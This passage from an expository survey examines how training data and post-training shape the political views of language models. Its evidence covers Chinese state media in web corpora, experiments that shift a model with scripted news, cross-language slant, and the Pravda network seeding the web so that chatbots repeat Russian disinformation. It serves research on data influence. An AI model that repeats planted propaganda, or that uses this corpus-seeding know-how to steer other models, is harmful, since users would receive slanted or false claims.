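Even a base model with no leaks of later text would reflect only what people printed and libraries kept. Books from Harvard's library make up 97.7% of TypewriterLM's corpus, while proceedings of the Old Bailey, the London criminal court where ordinary people gave evidence, make up 0.07%. If the Harl had flooded in 1910, such a corpus might well include the newspaper report, but probably not the frightened resident's diary. *Chronologic* has the same limit, since published writing mostly records the experience of elites. Its designers say that a model meant to represent people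 picked at random from the streets of 1850 would need a different benchmark, which would be very hard to build.

The main experiment by Yakura and colleagues shows how readily people treat a vintage model's answers as evidence of what everyone thought at the time. They assigned 240 adults in Britain and the United States to talk with either the vintage model talkie or GPT-5.5 and to predict the model's moral judgments. Before and after, participants rated how much people today and people a century ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating for people a century ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66 in the talkie group, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 in the GPT-5.5 group. Ratings of people today hardly changed in either group.

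Yakura and colleagues warn that talkie extends a written record dominated by literate and well-connected people, and that its answers don't establish what people in 1930 believed. Participants still changed their opinion of those people. Many had asked talkie about women, race and homosexuality, topics on which they expected the past to differ most from the present, so their impression of its values came from a narrow range of questions. They also lowered their ratings of people 20 years ago, by 0.38 points compared with 0.20 in the GPT-5.5 group, although talkie's corpus contains nothing about 2006.

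## How state-directed media reaches model answers

A vintage corpus contains what publishers of its time chose to print. In many countries today the government influences that choice, and it also publishes a great deal itself, usually free to read and in consistent wording. Waight, Yang and colleagues tested whether such text affects the answers of models built by companies in other countries. Their paper, *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, May 2026), reports six studies, five on China and one on 37 other countries. They say that no single study is decisive, so the argument depends on how well the six fit together.

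### State text in an open corpus

In their first study, Waight and colleagues checked whether text from the Chinese state appears in open training data. They compared two collections of articles, both of which they call *state-coordinated*, with 189.5 million Chinese-language pages in CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl. One collection had 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to scripts from the Communist Party's Publicity Department or another central body. The other had 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought".

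A page counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with a state-coordinated article. When no sequence repeats within a text, the measure is

similarity = shared sequences ÷ √(sequences in one text × sequences in the other)

and the threshold was 0.2. For example, an article with 400 sequences and a web page with 900 would have to share 120. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs just above the threshold. One judged that 86% of them involved copying, either from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 95% did.

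About 3.1 million pages matched, or 1.64% of the total. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Pages about football or the weather matched at close to the average rate. Some difference is unsurprising because the Party controls news about its leaders and meetings most tightly, but a model would also learn most from the state's wording on those subjects.

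Most of the matches are partial. Many web pages combine several texts, and the shared passages are often stock phrases that officials repeat. The 3.1 million is therefore a count of pages that contain some of the state's wording, not of reprinted articles.

*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers' article for a general audience in Good Authority, reports 41 times as much state-produced news as Chinese-language Wikipedia. The comparison is uneven because the Wikipedia count includes only pages at Wikipedia's own web address, while the state count includes copies anywhere. When Waight and colleagues searched for Wikipedia's text the same way they had searched for the state's, the ratio was about 12.

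### How the text loses its source

The researchers could identify only 12% of the matched pages as coming from a government or news site. The ten web domains with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machinery manufacturer.

State text can spread in stages. The Publicity Department sends out a script, and party and commercial newspapers print it as news. Other sites repost all or part of it, and people writing about the same subject pick up its phrases. Each copy has a new publisher, and later copies may not mention the first one. When corpus builders remove duplicate pages, their software may keep a repost and delete the original.

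A developer who blocked every known government and news site would therefore leave most of the matched pages in the corpus. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb-2, a multilingual web corpus, by web address and found that only 0.2% of its Chinese pages came from state media websites. The two corpora differ, but copying probably explains much of the gap between that figure and 1.64%. The experiments with warnings and attributions suggest that even when a page still names the source, a model trained on it may not retain the name.

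### Completing phrases from memory

Outsiders can't search OpenAI's or Anthropic's training corpora, so in the second study Waight and colleagues tested the finished models for traces of state-coordinated text. They used a statistical method to pick the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most typical of that text, and another 1,000 typical of other Chinese web text. They then gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and checked whether it produced nearly the same ending.

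Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases. They did at least as well on these as on ordinary web phrases. The comparison is demanding because most of the web examples the researchers give are standard disclaimers that Chinese sites print under articles.

A model might complete a phrase it has never seen if the ending is easy to guess. The researchers estimated that the state phrases were less predictable than the web phrases, which makes guessing an unlikely explanation. The test doesn't show whether a model learned a phrase from an official site or from a repost. A model that can recite a slogan also doesn't necessarily favour the government.

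The team has since repeated the test on newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Team member Solomon Messing reports on his site, solomonmg, that these models complete the phrases at much higher rates. Part of the increase may come from changes to the test. According to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, the newer models were also told to continue the text without comment. They could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64, and a match anywhere in the answer counted. These changes affect comparisons between old and new models more than the comparison between state and web phrases within one model.

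### Training a model on scripted news

The third study is the only one in which the researchers controlled what a model read. They used the added-pretraining method on Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little Chinese, and trained separate copies on up to 64,000 documents of one kind:

- news articles that the state had scripted;
- other articles from the state-controlled press, matched to the first set by broad topic, year and length;
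- general Chinese web text of similar length, without pages that resembled state-coordinated text.

They then gave every copy the same instruction training, mostly in English, so that it could answer questions. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about China, in Chinese, with those of a Llama that had received only the instruction training. For each question, GPT-4o chose the answer that reflected better on China. If the added text had no effect, it would choose the copy's answer about half the time.

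After only 6,400 scripted articles, the copy gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. This win rate doesn't measure how much more favourable the answers were. All three kinds of text raised it, scripted news the most and general web text the least.

Scripted news had a larger effect than either general Chinese web text or unscripted newspaper articles about Chinese affairs, so neither practice in Chinese nor reading news on those subjects fully explains it. The rest of the effect probably comes from what the scripts say and how they say it. But the topic categories were as broad as "local politics", so the scripted articles may have covered different events. The unscripted press also operates under state control, so subtracting its effect removes part of the influence that the study was trying to find.

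The answers to two of the questions, in paraphrase, show the kind of change involved.

| Added training text | Is China an autocracy? | Are local elections in China fair? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | To a certain extent |
| General web text | Yes | Yes, under a multi-party system |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, its system is a hybrid | Yes, but candidates need government approval |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy | Yes, and the government severely punishes misconduct |

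On the second question, the copy trained on general web text gave a more positive answer than the one trained on unscripted news, so single answers don't reliably show the overall pattern.

The effect was strongest for questions in simplified Chinese. It spread most to traditional Chinese and Japanese, and less to Korean, in line with how many tokens each language shares with simplified Chinese. English answers also shifted somewhat.

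The main findings held for the newer Llama 3.1 8B, but the effect weakened when the researchers translated the instruction training into Chinese. Post-training in a language may offset some of what a model absorbed from that language's news, and commercial developers do far more post-training than this experiment did. The copies were also trained on the state's text last, which gives it more influence than earlier text. The study shows that a few thousand documents of scripted news can shift a small model but, like any test that adds pretraining, it doesn't measure how far the same material has shifted ChatGPT.

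### The same question in Chinese and English

Based on the third study's results, commercial models that have absorbed Chinese state text should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that both answers in each pair were in the same language, and nine research assistants chose the more favourable one without knowing the language of the original prompts. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time on questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, on other questions.

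A larger test used language models as the judges.

| Model | Chinese-prompted answer more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

Questions about Britain and the United States produced no clear pattern, so the answers in Chinese weren't simply more polite about every government. It is harder to rule out that people who write in Chinese are fonder of China for reasons of their own. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, which national pride wouldn't explain. State media might explain it, but so might ordinary writers who sincerely sympathise with those countries.

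Waight and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Durmus and colleagues, who found that translating survey questions into Chinese didn't bring a model's answers closer to Chinese opinion. Durmus and colleagues measured agreement with the public on a wide range of subjects, while Waight and colleagues measured praise in answers to questions about the government, which could rise without bringing the model any closer to what people in China think.

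The fifth study repeated the comparison with real users' questions that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. It used 822 prompts from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. The researchers estimate that 1.7% of Chinese-language WildChat conversations concern Chinese politics. In a sample of 98 of these, 29 users wanted information or an opinion, while 46 wanted the model to write something, such as a school essay, so a slanted answer can end up in text that the user passes on.

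Messing reports that every newer model the team tested still favours the Chinese government more in Chinese than in English. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro is overwhelmingly favourable in English as well. A test that compares answers in two languages would miss a slant that is equally strong in both.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study tested whether the pattern extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues selected 37 countries, such as Vietnam, Hungary and Finland, that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. A country's own media can dominate the available text about its politics in such a language. The researchers asked four models roughly 134 questions per country, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

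In countries with less press freedom, models tended to answer more favourably about the government in the local language than in English. In countries with the freest press, answers differed little between the languages or were slightly more critical in the local one. The pattern was much the same with Spanish or Chinese as the baseline instead of English, with one exception. The trend did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages, so it is unlikely that some languages just produce warmer answers about any government.

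In the rerun on newer models, Messing reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers. The correlation covers 38 countries because the rerun adds China, for which the team used the fourth study's questions. According to the project's *Cross-National Audit* page, the rerun left out questions that a model refused to answer, whereas the original included them. GPT-5.5 refused 2.5% of questions, but DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%, so DeepSeek's remaining answers may not be typical.

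This is a correlation across a few dozen countries, only ten of which are in the two least free categories. Countries with little press freedom may also differ in how much text exists in their language, how thoroughly developers have post-trained models in it, or how popular the government really is, and the researchers didn't vary any of these factors.

### What is missing from the corpus

A government can also shift a corpus by preventing people from publishing. Suppose 1,000 web pages contain judgements of a government, and half are favourable.

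| What the government does | Favourable pages | Critical pages | Share favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Adds 500 favourable pages | 1,000 | 500 | 67% |
| Removes 400 critical pages | 500 | 100 | 83% |

The government in this invented example would have to publish 2,000 pages to reach 83% by adding pages alone. Removal is also harder to detect, because every remaining page could be the sincere work of an independent writer, and a search for scripted phrases would find nothing.

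*TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on an open multilingual model, applies this argument to Russian. It points out that most Russian-language web text comes from Russia, where the law suppresses views that contradict the state's on certain subjects, including LGBT rights. Agreement in the corpus on these subjects is therefore weak evidence that Russian speakers agree.

Independent publishers can also increase the share of state-controlled media in training text by withdrawing their own work. Li and colleagues examined pages from state and public media in the English corpus FineWeb, separating government-controlled outlets from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. The controlled outlets' share of these pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Most of the recent jump came after late 2024, when pages from the independent outlets fell several-fold, probably because those publishers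 had blocked crawlers.

Li and colleagues applied each outlet's 2025 classification to every year, so the American government's broadcasters, which were recently reclassified as controlled, count as controlled throughout. With the 2022 classifications, the rise is from 33% to 82%. State and public media of both kinds made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025. Their share is much larger in some smaller languages, at 7.8% for Belarusian and 17.8% for Uyghur, and controlled outlets supply about three fifths of that share in both languages.

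### How well the studies fit together

The evidence that state-directed media influences model answers is convincing except for the last step, the effect on commercial models. State text is in an open corpus, commercial models have memorised some of its phrases, and training a small model on similar text shifts its answers in the expected direction. Nobody has trained a large commercial model without the state's text and asked it the same questions. The differences in answers between languages fit the explanation, but they could partly come from sincere opinion, censorship or post-training. Other experiments have traced some national preferences to post-training.

 

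*Friend or Foe?* (2026) tested open models adapted for Ukrainian and Russian users on Russian disinformation. When tested in Russian, the Ukrainian-oriented model resisted the disinformation least, and the Russian-oriented model rejected it most strongly. The paper concludes that the make-up of the corpus, the languages it covers and the form of the prompt matter more than which country a model is meant for.

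Waight and colleagues expect an institution's influence to be strongest when it produces a lot of text, phrases its main ideas consistently, and uses a language with little other text and few speakers elsewhere. The consistency condition agrees with Krestnikov's finding that models absorb an organised set of errors more readily than scattered ones. A government can meet all of these conditions without having thought about AI. Margaret Roberts, one of the researchers, says in UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web* that the results aren't evidence that governments control their media with chatbots in mind, or that AI companies set out to please them. But she expects governments to have more reason to try to influence chatbots in future.

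### State media through web search

Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so state media can affect an answer even if it had no effect in training. FDD (2026), an American think tank, argues that chatbots often send users to state media because it is free to read, while many prominent Western outlets charge for access.

Li and colleagues tested whether state media can influence model answers, using 720 questions about 251 disputed territories. They gave four models articles from the state media of the countries involved. These articles can describe the same event in opposite ways, as in the study's examples of Russian outlets writing that Crimea "rejoined" Russia and Ukrainian outlets writing that Russia "annexed" it.

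Giving the models state media articles lowered their English answers' agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 tests, raised it in 2, and changed it little in the rest. Giving them Wikipedia articles instead raised agreement in 7 of 8 tests, which is unsurprising because Wikipedia was also the answer key. The answers differed most between languages when each model received only English-language state media from the country whose language the question was in. Pooling articles from all the rival claimants made the answers more consistent. The models were small or are now old, and Li and colleagues haven't repeated the test on newer ones.

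### Seeding the web on purpose

The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites, is the best-known suspected attempt to plant text for chatbots. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, concluded that the network seemed aimed more at chatbots than at human readers, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

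NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false story in 33.55% of responses, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no answer in 18.22% (infoDOCKET, 2025).

A later audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found that chatbots supported false claims much less often. In April 2025, its researchers put 13 English prompts to four chatbots from Britain and Switzerland, repeating each to allow for chance variation. Of 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support the claim. The audit criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for choosing obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting as failures some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation.

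Nearly all the citations appeared when narrow questions closely matched Pravda stories on subjects reputable outlets hadn't covered, such as detailed claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. The researchers attribute the citations to *data voids*, subjects on which a search finds little reliable information, and see little evidence of successful grooming.

The two explanations overlap, though, because a propagandist can look for a void and fill it. Lawfare describes how a false story can spread through fringe sites until search results contain little else. The 13-prompt audit also acknowledges that someone may create a void deliberately, but it used too few prompts to show how often this works. A chatbot that cites a page has found it by searching, so neither audit shows whether the network's articles have changed any model through training.

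## Whether political opinions come from pretraining or post-training

When a chatbot favours a government or a tax policy, the opinion could come from the text in its pretraining corpus or from the examples and preferences its developer chose for post-training. Developers need to know which, because redoing post-training is far cheaper than rebuilding a corpus of trillions of tokens. Studies that compare the political text in training data with models' answers point to pretraining, while studies that compare models before and after post-training point to post-training.

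### Political text in open training data

The most detailed evidence that political opinions come from pretraining is an audit of six datasets behind open models. The Allen Institute used four of them to build OLMo 3, two in pretraining and two in post-training. The other two are the pretraining corpora RefinedWeb and the Pile. Language models labeled a sample of documents from each dataset as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. On average, 5.4% of the pretraining documents were politically engaged, compared with 2.46% of the post-training documents. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six datasets.

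The auditors then compared documents and models on eight broad policies, such as a larger welfare state and tighter limits on immigration. For each policy, they had a language model find the documents that take a side, and calculated

document stance = (supporting − opposing) ÷ (supporting + opposing)

The researchers measured a model's stance using 239 statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. They put each statement to the model in 72 versions, collected 30 answers to each version, and applied the same formula to the counts of "agree" and "disagree" answers. A model that agrees half the time scores 0. Statements that the model answered consistently counted for more.

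Document stances and model stances had an average correlation of 0.88 across the eight policies, although the result for one older model, Pythia, wasn't statistically significant. An earlier version of the audit followed OLMo 2 through its training. The correlation was already 0.88 between the base model and its main corpus, and only slightly higher, at 0.93, between the final model and its last post-training dataset. The auditors conclude that pretraining probably sets the direction of a model's politics, but they can't tell whether post-training strengthens the opinions or only makes the answers more consistent.

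### How much a correlation of 0.88 proves

Each correlation is based on eight data points, so a correlation of 0.88 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.46 to 0.98. The eight policies also fall into two groups, as the stances in OLMo 2's training data show.

| Policy | Main pretraining corpus | Example answers | Preferences between answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
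| Liberal society | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Larger welfare state | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Open foreign policy | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Law and order | −0.15 | −0.39 | −0.22 |
| Limits on immigration | −0.17 | −0.67 | −0.36 |
| Free-market economics | −0.52 | −0.42 | −0.55 |
| Budget restraint | −0.56 | −0.53 | −0.78 |

The auditors classify the first four policies as left-leaning and the last four as right-leaning. A model that always supported the first four and always opposed the last four would have a correlation of 0.93 with the pretraining column. So a high correlation mostly means that the corpus and the model both lean left, and it would be just as high if post-training had made the model lean that way.

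The corpora are also too similar to tell apart. The average correlation between the stances in the four pretraining datasets is 0.96, and RefinedWeb and the Pile reach 0.997. A model's answers would therefore match a corpus it wasn't trained on about as well as its own. The auditors didn't change any model's training, and they acknowledge that the correlation between a model's answers and its training data doesn't establish a cause.

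Labelling errors could also skew the results. In an earlier version of the audit, the classifier mislabelled neutral news articles as left-leaning more often than as right-leaning, which could make a balanced corpus look left-leaning. The latest version combines two newer models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. When tested on human-labelled news articles, each model alone found only about half of the left-leaning articles but around 70% of the right-leaning ones. This error hides left-leaning text, so it makes the overall finding more believable.

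However, Qwen also assigned a side to about 10% of the neutral articles in the test. Only 5.4% of the pretraining documents were labelled political, so correcting for that error rate with the prevalence formula would give a negative share of political documents. The classifier must make far fewer mistakes on recipes and computer code than on neutral news, but a test on news can't measure how many.

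The auditors tried to check the result by counting pages from known news outlets. Of the pages they could match, left-leaning outlets supplied 85.9% in RefinedWeb, 84.6% in OLMo 3's main corpus and 79.9% in the smaller corpus that OLMo 3 trains on afterwards. But 74 of the 94 outlets on their list, or 79%, lean left. The average left-leaning outlet supplied about 1.6, 1.5 and 1.1 times as many pages as the average right-leaning one in the three corpora, respectively. These per-outlet ratios understate the left's lead if left-leaning outlets really are that much more common on the web.

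The check also isn't fully independent of the classifier, because it includes only pages that the classifier had already labelled left or right. Those pages make up less than 2% of each corpus. The check supports a modest left lean in web corpora but can't confirm its size. It also can't test the skew of the post-training data, which has no web addresses to match to outlets.

### Training on partisan text

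Researchers can test the cause more directly by changing what a model trains on. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) did this early on in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, training existing models further on partisan text. The models' leanings shifted with the text, and the researchers concluded that models pick up and reinforce the polarisation in their corpora.

They then turned the models into detectors of hate speech and misinformation. The detectors' overall performance stayed about the same whichever way the underlying model leaned, but their treatment of particular identity groups and partisan news sources varied with that leaning.

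In a more recent experiment, Waight and colleagues also changed a model's answers through additional pretraining on scripted Chinese news. Together these results show that political text can change a model's opinions, but like other tests that add pretraining, they don't show that it did so in the original training. Another limitation is that Feng and colleagues traced the effect into classifiers, not through the post-training that produces an assistant.

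### Seven models before and after post-training

In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Four of the models came from Chinese companies, two from American ones and one, Mistral, from France. The researchers wrote 79 short scenarios about a conflict between two countries. In one, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace and is shot down, and the two governments disagree about whether the pilot made a navigation error. They filled in the country names using all 28 pairs of eight countries and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably.

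To guard against accidental preferences, Bladon and Bent presented each country as both the aggressor and the defender, and in both positions in the text. They also asked the model which country had acted *less* justifiably, since a real preference for China should reverse the answer. They based their main results on the 31 scenarios where the answer reversed in at least 70% of the combinations of model and language.

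The answer scores are log-odds, averaged over both orders. Positive scores favour China, and 2.91 means odds of about 18 to 1. The table shows the Chinese models' scores in English.

| Model | Developer | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| GLM 4 | Zhipu | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Yi 1.5 | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 |

The three Western models moved away from China, by 0.72 to 2.04. Six of the seven models, all except Yi, therefore moved in the direction that Bladon and Bent associate with the developer's country or region. They conclude that this kind of bias comes from post-training.

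Qwen is the strongest case. Its base version showed no significant preference even though, according to Bladon and Bent, it had trained mainly on Chinese text. The post-trained version favoured China, on average about as much in routine types of dispute, such as those over airspace or trade, as in politically heated types. Among the heated types, its score ranged from 0.54 for technology export controls to 4.95 for sovereignty. Instructing it to answer as neutrally as possible reduced its score on the first question from 3.09 to 1.37 but didn't remove the preference. Between two invented countries, it even preferred Zhaodong, whose name sounds Chinese, to Bretherland, while Mistral preferred Bretherland. Qwen can't have been recalling facts about either country.

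The general pattern is much less certain. If each model were equally likely to move either way, there would be a 12.5% chance of at least six of the seven matching the prediction or at least six contradicting it. A test that also accounts for the size of the shifts gives a p-value of 0.032, but with only seven models, Qwen's large shift strongly affects the average.

Two of the six agreeing models are also hard to interpret. Mistral's base version put only 0.04% of its probability on the two answer letters, so its score depends on that small fraction. GLM's base version behaved so differently from the others that Bladon and Bent suspect it had already been trained on instruction data, and they exclude it from their claim that base models are close to neutral. Without these two, four of the remaining five models agree with the prediction.

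For the Western models, the predicted direction was away from China, which isn't the same as favouring the developer's own country. Post-trained Mistral rated France unfavourably when questioned in English (−1.46) and favoured it only when questioned in French (+0.45).

Qwen's score also depends on whether the model explains its reasoning before choosing. When Bladon and Bent asked it to do so in a sentence or two, the log-odds at the moment of choice fell from 2.91 to 0.84, and its choices split almost evenly between China and the other country. A user who asks for an explanation first would therefore see much less of the preference for China than appears in the forced choice.

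One result in the paper supports the pretraining side of the dispute. When the researchers switched the questions from English to Chinese, all seven base models became more favourable to China. The increases ranged from 0.06 to 0.81, and most were small. But if language made no difference, all seven models would move the same way only 1.6% of the time, so this pattern is less likely to be chance than the one in the paper's title. Claude translated the scenarios in the style of the state news agency Xinhua, so the translation itself may have favoured China. If it didn't, the increases in these base models probably come from the Chinese text in their corpora.

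### Models and the politics of their makers

Other studies compare finished models from different companies. *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) reports on one by Buyl and colleagues in *npj Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 19 models to describe, in the six official languages of the United Nations, 3,991 political figures born after 1850. Each model then rated how positively its own description portrayed the person.

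Western models were generally more positive about people associated with human rights and inclusivity. Chinese models were more positive about people associated with state stability and economic control, and more critical of Chinese dissidents. Models from the same country differed too. Google's Gemini favoured progressive values, while xAI's Grok leaned towards conservative nationalism. Alibaba's Qwen was more internationally minded than Baidu's Wenxiaoyan.

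This study is good evidence that a model's politics tend to resemble those of its makers, but a company chooses both the corpus and the post-training, so the resemblance could arise at either stage. The gap between Gemini and Grok suggests that company decisions may explain the differences better than national culture does. However, the two companies may also have trained on different text, since xAI has access to posts from the social network X. The results are also somewhat uncertain because each model rated its own descriptions, and models may differ in what they rate as positive.

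The resemblance is also uneven. Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025), in *Do language models favor their home countries?*, had four models rate six world leaders on a five-point scale. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, rated Xi Jinping higher than the other models did, but it rated Emmanuel Macron higher still. Mistral, a French model, didn't rate Macron higher than the models from other countries did. Grok rated Volodymyr Zelenskyy very favourably, contrary to the views xAI's chief, Elon Musk, was expressing at the time.

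Chang and colleagues distinguish bias caused by data from bias caused by *guardrails*, the rules and constraints that developers impose on a model's answers. They found signs of both in DeepSeek. Its low rating of Xi on human rights suggests that it had learned from Western coverage. But its written reasoning regularly included reminders to avoid sensitive subjects such as Taiwan and Xinjiang, and those subjects didn't appear in the final answer. Ordinary web pages seldom contain such reminders, so they more likely came from post-training or hidden instructions.

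In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 political issues and tried to change the models' positions by rewording the question, adding arguments or translating it. Translation was the most effective, and models tended to side with the country whose language was used. Alali and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the bias comes from pretraining. DeepSeek also supported the Chinese government on all five questions about China, while most of the other models opposed it on nearly all of them. They suggest that a model's politics are influenced by where it was developed. Both explanations are plausible, but the answers of finished models aren't enough to establish either.

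### How both sides can be right

The two main studies measured different things. The audit covered opinions on welfare, immigration and the environment, while Bladon and Bent measured which of two countries a model blames. A developer could leave a model's inherited views on welfare intact and still change, intentionally or not, how it discusses its own government. Bladon and Bent can't tell deliberate changes from side effects of training a model to be helpful or harmless.

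Base models also gave weak signals in both studies. The auditors found that base models mostly took the same sides as post-trained ones but answered so inconsistently that their scores were close to zero. Averaging thousands of answers can detect such a faint lean, but a forced choice on a few dozen scenarios can easily miss it. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that their base models may have had preferences the test missed.

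If a base model imitates a mixture of authors, it can look neutral even when those authors have strong opinions. Suppose that half of the authors it might be imitating would choose China 95% of the time, and the other half 5% of the time. The model as a whole chooses China 50% of the time, a log-odds of 0. If post-training raises the weight on the first half to 95%, the model chooses China 90.5% of the time, a log-odds of 2.25. In this example, the opinion came from pretraining, and post-training selected it without teaching the model anything new about China.

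Post-training also teaches models to decline to take sides. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of three models on political questions. The share of neutral answers rose from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen. Excluding neutral and unsure answers, Gemma was about as consistent as its base version (68.2% compared with 67.8%), and Qwen was more consistent (70.3% compared with 63.0%). A test that forces a choice between two countries cannot measure this change.

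Most comparisons of base and post-trained models on the left-right scale find that post-training adds to an existing lean. According to *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), earlier studies, mostly about the United States, show that post-trained models tend to lean further left than their base versions. The results of Santurkar and colleagues for OpenAI's early models fit this pattern.

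The audit's own figures suggest why.

| | Pretraining data | Post-training data |
|---|---|---|
| Politically engaged documents | 5.4% | 2.46% |
| Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one | 1.66 to 2.55 | 4.47 and 6.29 |

Political text is rarer in post-training data than in pretraining data, but much more one-sided. OLMo 2's main pretraining corpus takes up 22.4 terabytes, making it about 16,000 times as large as the 1.41-gigabyte set of example answers used in post-training. But post-training comes last and trains the model to give such answers as the assistant, whereas pretraining trains it to imitate many different writers.

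Some of this skew may come from safety training rather than political argument. When the auditors grouped the political documents in OLMo 3's example answers by topic, one of the common groups had keywords such as "harmful", "stereotypes", "respectful" and "assistant". The documents in this group look like refusals to write something offensive. A classifier might reasonably label such a refusal left-leaning, although its writer may only have wanted the model to be polite.

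Researchers can test these explanations on open models. Bladon and Bent suggest running their scenarios on OLMo versions saved after each stage of training, which would show when a preference appears and which step of post-training brings it out. To find out how much each stage contributes, researchers would also have to pretrain a model on each of two corpora, then post-train copies of each model in two different ways. Here are invented scores for four such models, in log-odds.

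| | Post-training X | Post-training Y |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus A | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Corpus B | 0.6 | 2.6 |

In this example, changing the corpus adds 0.4 to the score and changing the post-training adds 2.0, so post-training has five times the effect. But if the bottom-right score were 4.2, changing the corpus would add 0.4 under post-training X and 2.0 under post-training Y. Post-training would then be amplifying what the model learned from the corpus, and neither stage would account for a fixed share of the opinion.

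## Ways to correct viewpoint bias in training data

If post-training amplifies what a model learned from its corpus, a developer who wants the model to express different opinions may have to change the corpus too. The developer can choose different documents, reword existing ones, or add information about who wrote them. Developers also have to decide what mix of opinions to aim for, and people disagree about that at least as much as about the techniques.

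### Choosing different documents

Filtering takes little extra work because developers filter web text anyway. But the filters in earlier studies also removed dialect, pages from some regions and many mentions of named people and places, and models trained without opinion text lose some common sense. Switching to another ready-made corpus may not help, since the political audit found almost identical stances in the curated corpora.

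Reweighting keeps every page but shows some of them to the model more often. It works well only if the classifier labels pages accurately. In the earlier invented corpus, 3,800 political pages lean left by 3 to 1. The classifier misses a fifth of them and wrongly flags 960 neutral pages as political, so the developer measures a ratio of 2.2 to 1 and shows each page labelled "right" 2.2 times. The political pages still lean left by about 1.5 to 1, because the measured ratio was too low and the missed pages kept their old weight. Repetition also gives some writers more weight. If two outlets produced most of the right-leaning pages, the model mostly sees more of those two outlets, which may not represent what conservatives in general think.

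Neither method can supply text that nobody has put online. Someone has to collect it, and the best-documented case is Māori. *Power to the People?* (2022) reports that in 2018, Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days for Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand's far north. Te Hiku's speech recogniser is 92% accurate on Māori and 82% accurate on bilingual speech, according to *Maori text to speech model spurns big tech's values* (2026).

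The community refused to hand the recordings to outside companies, arguing that sharing them would let people with no connection to the language shape its future. According to ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, covers all of Te Hiku's partnerships with outside organisations. RNZ (2024), New Zealand's public broadcaster, also published conditions for using broadcast recordings in Te Hiku's tools. It ruled out financial gain from access to the recordings and asked for a review of whether the tools had become better at dialects and at names no longer in use.

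*Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (2024) argues that such projects return authority over a language to the people who speak it. That seems right about who makes the decisions. But the accuracy figures measure speech transcription, so they don't show that a model trained on the recordings would describe the world differently. The recordings are also a small amount of data. At 150 words a minute, 300 hours of speech is 2.7 million words, while pretraining corpora contain trillions of tokens.

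The licence also protects the community by keeping the recordings out of general-purpose corpora, but this means the largest models go on learning about Māori life from whatever else is online. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024) asks developers to accept this and follow the guidance of the communities concerned. Taking the data anyway would make a corpus more varied, but it would overrule the people the corpus was supposed to represent.

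### Swapping words

*Counterfactual augmentation* keeps the original documents and adds altered copies. To reduce gender bias, for example, a program copies each sentence and swaps words such as "he" and "she", so the training data mentions male and female engineers equally often.

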